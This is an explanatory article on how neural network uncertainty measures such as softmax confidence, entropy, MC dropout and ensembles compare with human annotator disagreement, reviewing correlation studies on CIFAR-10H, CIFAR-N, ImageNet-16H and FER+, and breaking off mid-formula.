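# Neural Network Uncertainty Estimates Compared with Human Uncertainty

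## What model uncertainty and human uncertainty are, and how they are compared

A neural network that classifies images or answers multiple-choice questions assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers treat those probabilities as a measure of the network's uncertainty. Human uncertainty shows up when annotators give the same photograph different labels, rate themselves as less confident, or take longer to answer. Research on *uncertainty alignment* compares human and model uncertainty on the same items, mainly to find out whether models are also uncertain about the items that people are uncertain about.

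Whether model uncertainty matches human uncertainty matters when a system uses the model's uncertainty to choose which cases people review. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, mention medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and fraud detection, where a system can flag its uncertain predictions for human review. If the flagged cases are not the ones people find hard, reviewers spend their time on easy cases and never see the ones people would disagree about. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, state the underlying assumption as a hypothesis that images that divide human annotators should also be images on which models have low confidence or high entropy, or on which several models give different predictions. Both teams tested image classifiers and found correlations that were moderate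 at best. The meaning of such a correlation depends on which measures of model and human uncertainty the researchers used, and there are several of each.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

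pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

The simplest uncertainty score is the *softmax confidence*, the highest probability in the list:

C = maxᵢ pᵢ

Here it is 0.844. A higher value means less uncertainty, so some researchers use 1 − C instead. *Predictive entropy* takes in the whole list:

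H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when every class has an equal share. The cat picture has an entropy of 0.524 nats out of a possible 1.099. Singh and Pakrashi divide entropy by ln K, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a task with eight classes can be compared with one that has ten.

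Confidence and entropy often move together, but two images with the same confidence can have different entropies. In a ten-class task, an image with a softmax confidence of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats if the remaining 0.1 falls on a single class. If the 0.1 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the entropy is 0.545 nats, about two thirds higher. With only two classes, images with the same confidence always have the same entropy, because the top probability determines the other one. Studies that correlate human doubt with different scores may therefore reach somewhat different results, even with the same network and images.

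### Several predictions in place of one

Both scores come from a single run of a single network. In a well-known objection to trusting such scores, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) argued that people often misread the softmax output as the model's confidence. In the paper's example, an input is far from all the training data. The network extends its learned pattern in a straight line, the logits grow large, and softmax gives one class a probability of 1. Many other functions would have fitted the training data about as well but given a different answer for that input, and the single network's output does not reflect them.

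Their remedy reuses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. In *MC dropout* (the letters stand for Monte Carlo, the general name for estimation by random sampling) it stays on. The same input goes through the network T times, each time with different units missing, and the probabilities are averages over the passes:

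p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, ωₜ)

where ωₜ is the set of weights left in pass t. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, or the variance across passes, then serves as the uncertainty score. Gal and Ghahramani derived the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which one keeps a probability distribution over possible networks instead of settling on one. In practice the number of passes need not be enormous. The experiments in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods on two-class problems, used 200, and a change to 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

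A *deep ensemble* reaches the same end by a more expensive and more literal route. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained M separate networks with the same architecture on the same data. Only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples differed. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

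p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

They recommended an ensemble of five networks (M = 5) as a default. They also suggested that MC dropout is better seen as a low-compute ensemble whose members share weights than as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior, because a sensible approximation has to depend on the data and engineers often choose the dropout rate without using the data. In the paper's tests, ensembles matched or beat MC dropout. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, still calls ensembles a very strong baseline. An ensemble requires training M networks and running all of them for every prediction.

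Several predictions also show how much they disagree, which a single prediction cannot show. Suppose two networks classify a picture, and one gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1 while the other gives cat 0.1 and dog 0.9. The average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. On another picture, both networks give 0.5 and 0.5. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but this time the uncertainty comes from each network's own prediction rather than from disagreement between them.

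### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, using terms from statistics. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the input itself. A photograph may be so blurred that cat and dog are both reasonable answers, and more training data would not change that. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a network trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats and has low confidence in its predictions for them, and training on more pictures of cats would fix this.

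For an ensemble, or for repeated passes with dropout, the usual way to separate the two is a subtraction:

total = entropy of the averaged prediction

aleatoric = average of the members' own entropies

epistemic = total − aleatoric

In the example of the contradictory networks, each network has an entropy of 0.325, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is 0.368. Where both networks gave even odds, the aleatoric part is the full 0.693 and the epistemic part is zero. In information theory, the epistemic part is called the mutual information between the prediction and the model's weights.

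Whether we should expect human disagreement to follow a model's aleatoric (data) uncertainty depends on the task. Valdenegro-Toro classifies human disagreement as aleatoric. Mendes and colleagues lean the same way for pictures of cars and aeroplanes, because almost everyone knows how to recognise a car, so doubt must come from noise or ambiguity in the picture. They add that annotators' votes alone measure only total uncertainty. If the same annotators are asked for the capital of a distant country, they will disagree because some of them don't know it, even though the question is unambiguous.

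The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than its popularity suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces that popularity to work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, and argues for a replacement. One difficulty is that the boundary depends on how the problem is described. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the outcome better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for ensembles, notes that measuring additional features of each item can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though collecting more items of the same sort cannot. For example, if an animal is blurred in one photograph, a second photograph from a better camera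 would often make it identifiable.

Another difficulty is that researchers define "epistemic" uncertainty differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each of which gives its answer a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum when the two models give opposite answers. If it depends on how many plausible models remain, it is close to zero. Some researchers instead define it by how well the training data support the prediction.

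The subtraction formula also has a problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can make epistemic uncertainty equal to both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more training data. In the proof's example, no amount of ordinary data reveals a certain yes-or-no fact, but a single observation of another kind does. The formula counts all the uncertainty about that fact as epistemic, even though more training data removes none of it. Any claim that people's doubt matches a model's "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

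### What people's votes, ratings and delays measure

Most comparisons take the human side from votes. Several annotators label the same item, and *vote entropy* is the entropy of the shares that the labels receive:

H(votes) = −Σᵢ vᵢ ln vᵢ

where vᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i. Singh and Pakrashi describe a photograph of a face that seven annotators out of ten label as surprise and three as fear. Its vote entropy is 0.611 nats, or 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1, given the eight emotions on offer. Unanimous votes give zero. The formula is the one for predictive entropy with votes in place of probabilities, which is a large part of its appeal, since researchers can put the two numbers side by side without any conversion.

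The same ten votes can also be used as a training target. A *hard label* records only the most common answer, so a network trained on hard labels gets the same target for this face as it would if all ten annotators had chosen surprise. A *soft label* keeps the proportions, 0.7 for surprise and 0.3 for fear.

Vote entropy measures disagreement within a group, which can differ from the uncertainty of its members. If ten people each think that a blurred animal is probably a cat, with about 60% confidence, all ten answer "cat" and the vote entropy is zero, although nobody was sure. Vote entropy reaches its maximum for two labels when five people are certain that an ambiguous facial expression shows anger and five others are certain that it shows disgust. When only a handful of people vote, their shares are also only a rough estimate of how a larger crowd would have voted.

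*Self-rated confidence* is meant to measure individual uncertainty directly, by asking annotators how sure they are of each answer they give. Mendes and colleagues treat these ratings, along with disagreement, as a signal of the uncertainty that people perceive. In the example of the blurred animal, ratings would have shown the doubt that the unanimous vote hid. But ratings depend on how well people can assess their own judgement, and annotators may differ in what they mean by "fairly sure" or "very sure".

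*Response time* does not require introspection. The idea that people answer more slowly when they are less certain goes back to a 1952 experiment by the psychologist William Hick. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses average response time to measure individual uncertainty and vote entropy to measure group uncertainty. One of its data sets has both measures for the same 421 general-knowledge questions, which psychologists had put to older adults. Even in this data set, the times are averages over many respondents, so they describe a typical person's hesitation. A slow answer can also have other causes, such as a long question.

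A model's probabilities do not clearly correspond to any of these three human measures. An output of 0.7 could mean that 70% of annotators are forecast to choose the label, which makes vote entropy the natural measure to compare it with. It could also mean a 70% chance that the answer is right, which is closer to what people report when they rate their own confidence. Studies seldom argue for either reading and mostly use whichever human measure their data set includes.

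### Putting the two in one number

With one uncertainty score per item from the model and one from people, researchers usually summarise the match with a correlation coefficient. *Pearson's* coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie along a straight line:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation. *Spearman's* coefficient, with the symbol ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. It replaces each score by its place in the order from lowest to highest, with tied items sharing the average of their places, and so it measures whether the two orders agree, whatever the spacing.

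The difference between Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ matters for neural networks because many of them are nearly certain about most items. Suppose that four pictures have vote entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and that a model's entropies for them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 1.0. The order is identical, so ρ is 1, but r is only 0.80 because one of the model's values is much larger than the rest. Mendes and colleagues report Pearson's coefficient, while Singh and Pakrashi, and Moore and colleagues, report Spearman's, so a correlation of 0.3 in one paper is not quite the same finding as 0.3 in another. Softmax confidence falls as uncertainty rises, so a *negative* correlation between confidence and vote entropy is evidence of alignment.

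### Calibration is a different property

Most research on model uncertainty has aimed for calibration rather than a match with human uncertainty. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of a correct answer given a confidence of p should equal p, for every p between 0 and 1.

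No finite test set can check every value of p separately, so the usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the averages within each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is the bin's average confidence. A bin with an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.7 contributes a gap of 0.1, weighted by the bin's share of all predictions. The result depends partly on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Moore and colleagues increased the number of bins as long as accuracy kept rising from one bin to the next.

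That formula does not include human opinion, so a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unsure about different items than people are. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs in 200 photographs. Half are badly blurred, though the photographer knows which animal is in each, and half are sharp pictures of unusual breeds. The model has learned to use fur colour, which is still visible in the blurred photographs but is misleading for the unusual breeds. If the model is calibrated, it will be less sure about the unusual breeds, whereas people will be less sure about the blurred photographs.

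| | 100 blurred photographs | 100 sharp photographs of unusual breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence on each | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model's correct answers | 90 | 60 |
| Model's predictive entropy, in nats | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Human votes for the right animal on each | 60% | 100% |
| Vote entropy, in nats | 0.673 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is zero, but the correlation between the model's entropy and vote entropy is −1 by either Pearson's or Spearman's formula, so the model's entropy is highest where people have no doubt. A model that returns 0.5 for every picture in a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs is also calibrated, but its uncertainty has no correlation with people's because it never varies. Conversely, a model may rank the pictures by difficulty exactly as people do while all its confidences are far too close to 1, which gives a ρ of 1 and a high calibration error.

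Overconfidence of that sort has a standard repair, *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. For the cat picture with scores of 3, 1 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629 and raises the entropy from 0.524 to 0.906 nats. Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the T that minimises the average of −ln q for the correct classes on a fresh set of labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error of one 2017-era network from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting only T.

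Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove two properties of temperature scaling that explain its popularity. Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the model's probabilities, unless they are already equal. Temperature scaling is also the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the model's answer, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. They also warn that if the model makes no mistakes on the fresh examples used to fit the temperature, which can easily happen when there are few of them, the best-fitting temperature is zero and the rescaled model becomes completely certain of every answer.

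Dividing the logits by a temperature T keeps the order of the classes within each picture but can change how the pictures rank by confidence, and comparisons with people depend on that ranking. With two classes, the ranking stays the same because the division shrinks every gap between logits in the same proportion, so Spearman's ρ doesn't change. Suppose instead that a model with ten classes gives one picture probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 on two classes, and gives another 0.93 on one class, with the remaining 0.07 spread evenly over the other nine. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.55, so the model is now more confident about the first picture than the second. Recalibrating a model can therefore raise or lower its correlation with human uncertainty without changing any of its answers.

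## Six uncertainty methods against human labels on three image sets

Mendes and colleagues compared six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, including recalibration, with the votes of human annotators on three sets of images. They expected a strong correlation that would weaken as the images became harder to classify. The correlations reached at most 0.24 on one set and 0.35 on another, and were practically zero on the third. They did not decline steadily from easy images to hard ones.

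### The images and their annotators

Two of the three sets reuse CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels, so people sometimes mistake a deer for a horse.

*CIFAR-10H* adds human votes to the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's test set. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 per picture and at least 47 for each. They preferred small pictures partly because people make so few mistakes on sharp ones that a modest number of votes would show little disagreement. Participants had no time limit. Every 20 trials they saw an obvious picture as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the answers of 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

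*CIFAR-N* covers the 50,000 training pictures instead. Wei, Zhu and colleagues built it for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) to study labelling errors as they occur in practice, so they rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern. Workers had two minutes for each batch of ten pictures and earned a bonus if they completed more batches than average. The ten-class version, CIFAR-10N, has three labels per picture, and the hundred-class version, CIFAR-100N, has one.

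*ImageNet-16H* consists of larger photographs. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) made 4,800 images by distorting each of 1,200 ImageNet photographs, from 16 classes, at four strengths. The distortion, called phase noise, randomly shifts the light and dark patterns that make up a picture. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, about six per image, and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high.

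Mendes and colleagues correctly report about fifty votes per image for CIFAR-10H, but their figure of "approximately four to six" for the other two sets is slightly low for ImageNet-16H and too high for either version of CIFAR-N. They don't say which version of CIFAR-N they used, but measuring disagreement requires more than one label per image, so their vote entropies presumably come from CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image.

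### How the comparison worked

Mendes and colleagues used ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. For the two CIFAR sets, they trained an 18-layer ResNet18 on a random 80% of the pictures and tested it on the other 20%. If they split CIFAR-10H itself this way, the network had 8,000 training pictures, about a sixth of the usual number, and was probably a mediocre classifier. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on 9,000 of the same pictures with ordinary hard labels, and these averaged 83.5% accuracy on the rest of CIFAR-10. Such networks exceed 90% when trained on the standard training set. For ImageNet-16H, Mendes and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet50, trained it further on undistorted photographs and tested it on the distorted ones.

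The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds. They measured human uncertainty as vote entropy on all three sets, so the reported correlations do not use the confidence ratings in ImageNet-16H. They measured model uncertainty as the predictive entropy of the averaged MC dropout passes and compared the two using Pearson's correlation coefficient.

The baseline is ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Lowering this loss pushes the network toward certainty on every training image. The *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained this way.

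*EUAT*, short for error-driven uncertainty aware training, comes from the same research group. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2024), in *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training*, start with a network that has already had ordinary training, and sort its training images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Further training then uses a different loss for each group:

correctly classified: L = CE + H

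misclassified: L = CE − H

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss and H is the predictive entropy. Lowering L makes the network more certain about images it already gets right and less certain about its mistakes. After each pass through the images, the procedure sorts them again, because some will have changed groups.

*CALS* (class-adaptive label smoothing) also changes the loss, by adding penalties that discourage overconfidence. Training adjusts the penalty weight separately for each class, so a class on which the network tends to be overconfident can receive a larger weight.

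*Isotonic regression*, like temperature scaling, doesn't change the trained network, but it allows a more flexible correction than division by a single number. It measures how often the network is right at each level of confidence on a separate set of labelled images. It then fits the staircase-shaped curve that comes closest to those rates and never decreases. If predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right 75% of the time, the curve changes 0.9 to roughly 0.75.

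*DEUP*, or direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), trains a second model to predict the first model's loss on a new input. It then subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, if one is available, and treats the remainder as epistemic uncertainty.

### The correlations

Pearson correlations between model entropy and vote entropy, from Mendes and colleagues (for DEUP, the model's score is not an entropy):

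| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with MC dropout | 0.22 | 0.0026 | 0.34 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.0051 | 0.35 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.0046 | 0.32 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.0042 | 0.35 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.0030 | 0.02 |

Except for DEUP, the choice of method made little difference. The other five methods' correlations with human uncertainty lie within 0.03 of one another on CIFAR-10H and within 0.05 on ImageNet-16H. The paper reports a single figure for each method and no spread across the ten seeds, so isotonic regression's small lead on CIFAR-10H could be chance. Even for the best results, a straight-line fit to the model's uncertainty accounts for only about 6% of the variation in human uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and 12% on ImageNet-16H, as given by the square of Pearson's coefficient.

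EUAT does improve how well a network's uncertainty tracks its own errors. In the 2024 paper, Mendes and colleagues found that it raised the correlation between the two from 0.576 to 0.626 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.546 to 0.655 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Yet the match with human votes was no better with EUAT than with ordinary training, and on ImageNet-16H it was slightly worse. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different training and test images, but it suggests that a network's uncertainty can become a better guide to its errors without becoming more like human uncertainty.

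The higher correlations on ImageNet-16H may be partly due to its four strengths of distortion. Heavy distortion makes people disagree and tends to make networks less certain, so the two kinds of uncertainty could correlate across the whole set even if they were unrelated among equally distorted images. Separate correlations for each strength would show how much of the 0.35 comes from this, but the paper reports only the pooled figure.

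Steyvers and colleagues had already estimated how similar people and networks are on the same images. They fitted a statistical model in which each person or network has an underlying score for every class, and estimated how strongly two classifiers' scores correlate once the true class is taken into account. At the mildest distortion, the correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The 0.4 is a correlation between class scores and the 0.35 is a correlation between entropies, so they measure different things. Both show that people and networks have something in common on these images, and the 0.7 shows that people have a good deal more in common with each other.

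### Why DEUP scores so low

DEUP's near-zero results follow partly from its purpose. Let μᵢ be the true probability of label i for an image and fᵢ the probability that the network gives it. Lahlou and colleagues split the expected loss as follows:

expected loss = −Σᵢ μᵢ ln fᵢ

aleatoric part = −Σᵢ μᵢ ln μᵢ

epistemic part = expected loss − aleatoric part

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true label distribution. If annotators' votes are a sample from that distribution, vote entropy estimates the quantity that DEUP subtracts.

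A perfect version of DEUP need not correlate with human disagreement, because its ideal score is the expected loss minus the aleatoric part. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat, 40% call it a dog, and the network gives the same probabilities. The expected loss and the aleatoric part are both 0.673 nats, so the ideal score is zero even though people disagree widely. If everyone calls a sharp picture a cat but the network gives that label a probability of only 0.2, the aleatoric part is zero and the ideal score is 1.609 nats.

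However, Mendes and colleagues may not have made the subtraction. In their 2024 experiments, they scored DEUP by loss values alone. A loss measured against hard labels still largely misses ambiguity. If a network gives "deer" a probability of 0.95 and the official label is deer, the loss is only 0.05, no matter how much the annotators disagreed.

The 2024 paper's version of DEUP also seems to have worked poorly even for its intended purpose. On CIFAR-10, its scores had a correlation of 0.297 with the network's own errors, while the correlations for the other methods were all between 0.53 and 0.63. The second model learned from a validation set with only 10% of the data, and the network misclassified fewer than one picture in ten, so there were few large errors to learn from. DEUP's results in the table are therefore weak evidence about whether epistemic uncertainty in general resembles human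 doubt.

### Easy, medium and difficult images

To test whether the match weakens on harder images, Mendes and colleagues sorted each image by who classified it correctly. An image was easy if both the annotators' combined answer and the network's answer were right, medium if only the annotators were right, and difficult if the annotators were wrong, whatever the network answered. Within these groups the correlations were:

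| Method | CIFAR-10H: easy | medium | difficult | ImageNet-16H: easy | medium | difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with MC dropout | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
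| DEUP | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-N, no group had a correlation above 0.04 with any method.

These correlations follow a pattern, although Mendes and colleagues saw no clear one. On both image sets, all six methods have their lowest correlation in the medium group. Most methods have their highest on the difficult images, whereas Mendes and colleagues had predicted that the correlations would fall steadily with difficulty.

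The sorting rule may produce much of this pattern by itself, because being right is closely tied to being certain. In a hypothetical set of 100 images, vote entropy is always 0.1 when the annotators are right and 0.6 when they are wrong, and the network's entropy follows the same rule for its own answers. Both are right on 80 images, both are wrong on 10, only the network is wrong on 5, and only the annotators are wrong on 5. The correlation over all 100 images is 0.61, but it disappears within each group because at least one of the two entropies is constant. Both entropies are always 0.1 among the easy images. Among the medium images, vote entropy is always 0.1 and the network's is always 0.6. Among the difficult images, the network's entropy varies, but vote entropy is always 0.6.

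Real entropies overlap far more than this, but selection has an effect in the same direction. In the medium group, the annotators are right, so most of their votes will agree and vote entropy will usually be low. The difficult group contains many kinds of split votes and both correct and incorrect network answers, so a stronger correlation is possible. The groups also contain different images for each method, because a network trained with EUAT and one trained with CALS make different mistakes.

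The group of difficult CIFAR-10H images must also be small, because the majority of about fifty annotators is rarely wrong. The paper gives no group sizes, but if the group had 50 images, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. The differences between easy and difficult images in the table could easily be noise. A fairer test would measure difficulty independently of the answers being compared, for example by the strength of the distortion in ImageNet-16H.

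### A weak correlation or none

The paper describes its main result in two incompatible ways. The abstract says current methods "only weakly align with human intuition", while the conclusion reports "no significant correlation" between human and model uncertainty. The results section gives p-values below 0.05 for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H and above 0.05 for CIFAR-N. A p-value below 0.05 means that, if the two quantities were unrelated, fewer than one sample in twenty would show a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed.

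By that standard, the abstract is right about two of the three sets, and the conclusion is right only about CIFAR-N. On CIFAR-10H, with 2,000 test images, any correlation above about 0.044 is significant, and the correlation of 0.24 is more than five times that. On ImageNet-16H, the threshold would be about 0.028 even if the test used all 4,800 images. Five of the methods easily exceed it, but DEUP, at 0.02, does not.

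A statistically significant correlation can still be too small to be useful, and 0.24 is small for a system that has to send the right images to human reviewers. The hypothesis of a *strong* correlation fails on all three sets. Mendes and colleagues also suggest that people and models assess uncertainty by fundamentally different mechanisms. Their data can't establish that, since unreliable votes or a poorly trained network would also lower the correlation.

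### The near-zero result on CIFAR-N

CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N contain the same kind of pictures in the same ten classes, and Mendes and colleagues used the same type of network for both. Yet the baseline correlation is 0.22 on CIFAR-10H and 0.0026 on CIFAR-10N. Too little disagreement among annotators can't explain the low correlation on CIFAR-10N, because Wei and colleagues report that its three annotators were unanimous on only 60% of the pictures.

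The annotators' mistakes were not random either. They confused trucks with cars, and animals with other animals, far more often than they made other errors. Wei and colleagues also grouped the pictures within each class by appearance and found that the pattern of wrong labels differed between groups by much more than chance would allow (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). If the votes depend on what is in the picture, a network's uncertainty should have at least some relation to them. It had almost none, and none of the several possible explanations has been confirmed.

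The CIFAR-10N votes may be too few and too careless to measure disagreement well. Each picture has only three, and about 18% of individual labels are wrong, against about 5% in CIFAR-10H. Some of the disagreement clearly came from the workers rather than the pictures. Wei and colleagues divided the pictures into ten batches at random, so the batches should have been about equally hard, but the share of pictures with unanimous labels ranged from 40% in one batch to 70% in another. They suspect that more workers submitted careless labels in the worst batch. Such noise weakens a correlation, but to reduce it from 0.22 to 0.005, it would have to hide nearly all the information the votes carry about the pictures. That seems unlikely, because the votes contain regular confusions between trucks and cars.

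The network may also have been tested on pictures it saw in training, since the votes in CIFAR-N are for CIFAR-10's training pictures. It would then be almost certain about most of them, whatever people thought. The 80/20 split that Mendes and colleagues describe would prevent this. But they also write that they evaluated models on "the same test set used for human annotations", and CIFAR-N has no votes for the standard test set, so it isn't clear which pictures they used.

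The votes could also have been attached to the wrong pictures. This has happened in at least one published copy of the data, the copy of CIFAR-10N distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. TensorFlow's developers corrected the matching of annotations to images in version 1.0.2. According to the loading instructions in *cifar 10 100n*, a code page for the data set, TensorFlow's copy of CIFAR-10 also lists the pictures in a different order from the copy used with PyTorch, the library Mendes and colleagues used. If they had combined votes in one order with pictures in the other, all six methods would have given correlations near zero, which is what they found.

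There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up in their study, and one result counts against it. When they trained the network on soft labels made from human votes, the correlation on CIFAR-N rose to 0.09. Scrambled votes could not have taught the network anything that carried over to new pictures, so if the test pictures were new to it, at least some votes must have been paired with the right pictures. They call this correlation insignificant too, but with 10,000 test pictures the threshold for significance would be only about 0.02. A correlation of 0.09 would be insignificant only with fewer than about 475 pictures.

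A mismatch between votes and pictures would be easy to detect. When they are correctly paired, the majority label agrees with the official class for about 91% of CIFAR-10N pictures. If the order were scrambled, agreement would fall to around 10%, and the sorting rule would have put about nine in ten pictures into the difficult group.

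## Eight image classifiers on everyday objects and facial expressions

Singh and Pakrashi compared eight networks with people on CIFAR-10H, where Mendes and colleagues had found correlations of about 0.2, and on FER+, a set of face photographs with ten votes each. They tested whether each network is less certain about images that people disagree on, and whether the networks also disagree with one another on those images. Both relations were weak on CIFAR-10H and moderate on FER+. On 50.4% of all CIFAR-10H images, people disagree while all eight networks agree, but that figure depends heavily on whether a single stray vote counts as disagreement.

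### The faces and the networks

FER+ was created to correct the labels in FER, a set of face images found by searching the web for emotion-related keywords. The original labels were only about 65% accurate. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten crowd workers to relabel each face. Each worker chose one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt.

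They had first tried stopping as soon as two workers agreed, but the labels were still poor. On 10,000 of the images, they then checked how often fewer workers would have reached the same majority as all ten. Three workers matched it only 46% of the time, and seven matched it a little over 80% of the time. Votes on emotions are unstable, so even ten of them give only a rough estimate of how a large crowd would divide.

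Singh and Pakrashi used three ResNets, three EfficientNets and two MobileNetV3s. EfficientNets and MobileNetV3s are designed for good accuracy with little computation. All eight networks were already trained on other pictures, and Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned them, meaning they continued the training on the new task. The training targets were hard labels, taken from the majority vote for FER+ and from the official labels for CIFAR-10. The test sets contained 3,572 faces and the 10,000 CIFAR-10H pictures.

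### One network at a time

The table gives Spearman correlations with vote entropy. For softmax confidence, a negative value is the sign of a match.

| Network | CIFAR-10H: confidence | CIFAR-10H: entropy | FER+: confidence | FER+: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | −0.276 | 0.275 | −0.470 | 0.474 |
| ResNet34 | −0.237 | 0.235 | −0.450 | 0.450 |
| ResNet50 | −0.243 | 0.241 | −0.420 | 0.421 |
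| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.340 | 0.344 | −0.438 | 0.442 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | −0.344 | 0.346 | −0.550 | 0.554 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | −0.317 | 0.327 | −0.413 | 0.416 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | −0.344 | 0.346 | −0.488 | 0.491 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | −0.350 | 0.347 | −0.451 | 0.453 |

Every network had a higher correlation on faces than on objects. Only EfficientNet-B1 reached the upper end of the FER+ range, and the other seven networks were between 0.41 and 0.49. The largest ResNet had lower correlations than the smallest on both sets.

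Confidence and entropy give nearly the same correlation for every network, and the largest gap in the table is 0.010. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but a high confidence leaves little to spread. The limit is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory which *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) extends. For one prediction with K classes and a softmax confidence of C, it becomes

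H ≤ −C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C) + (1 − C) ln(K − 1)

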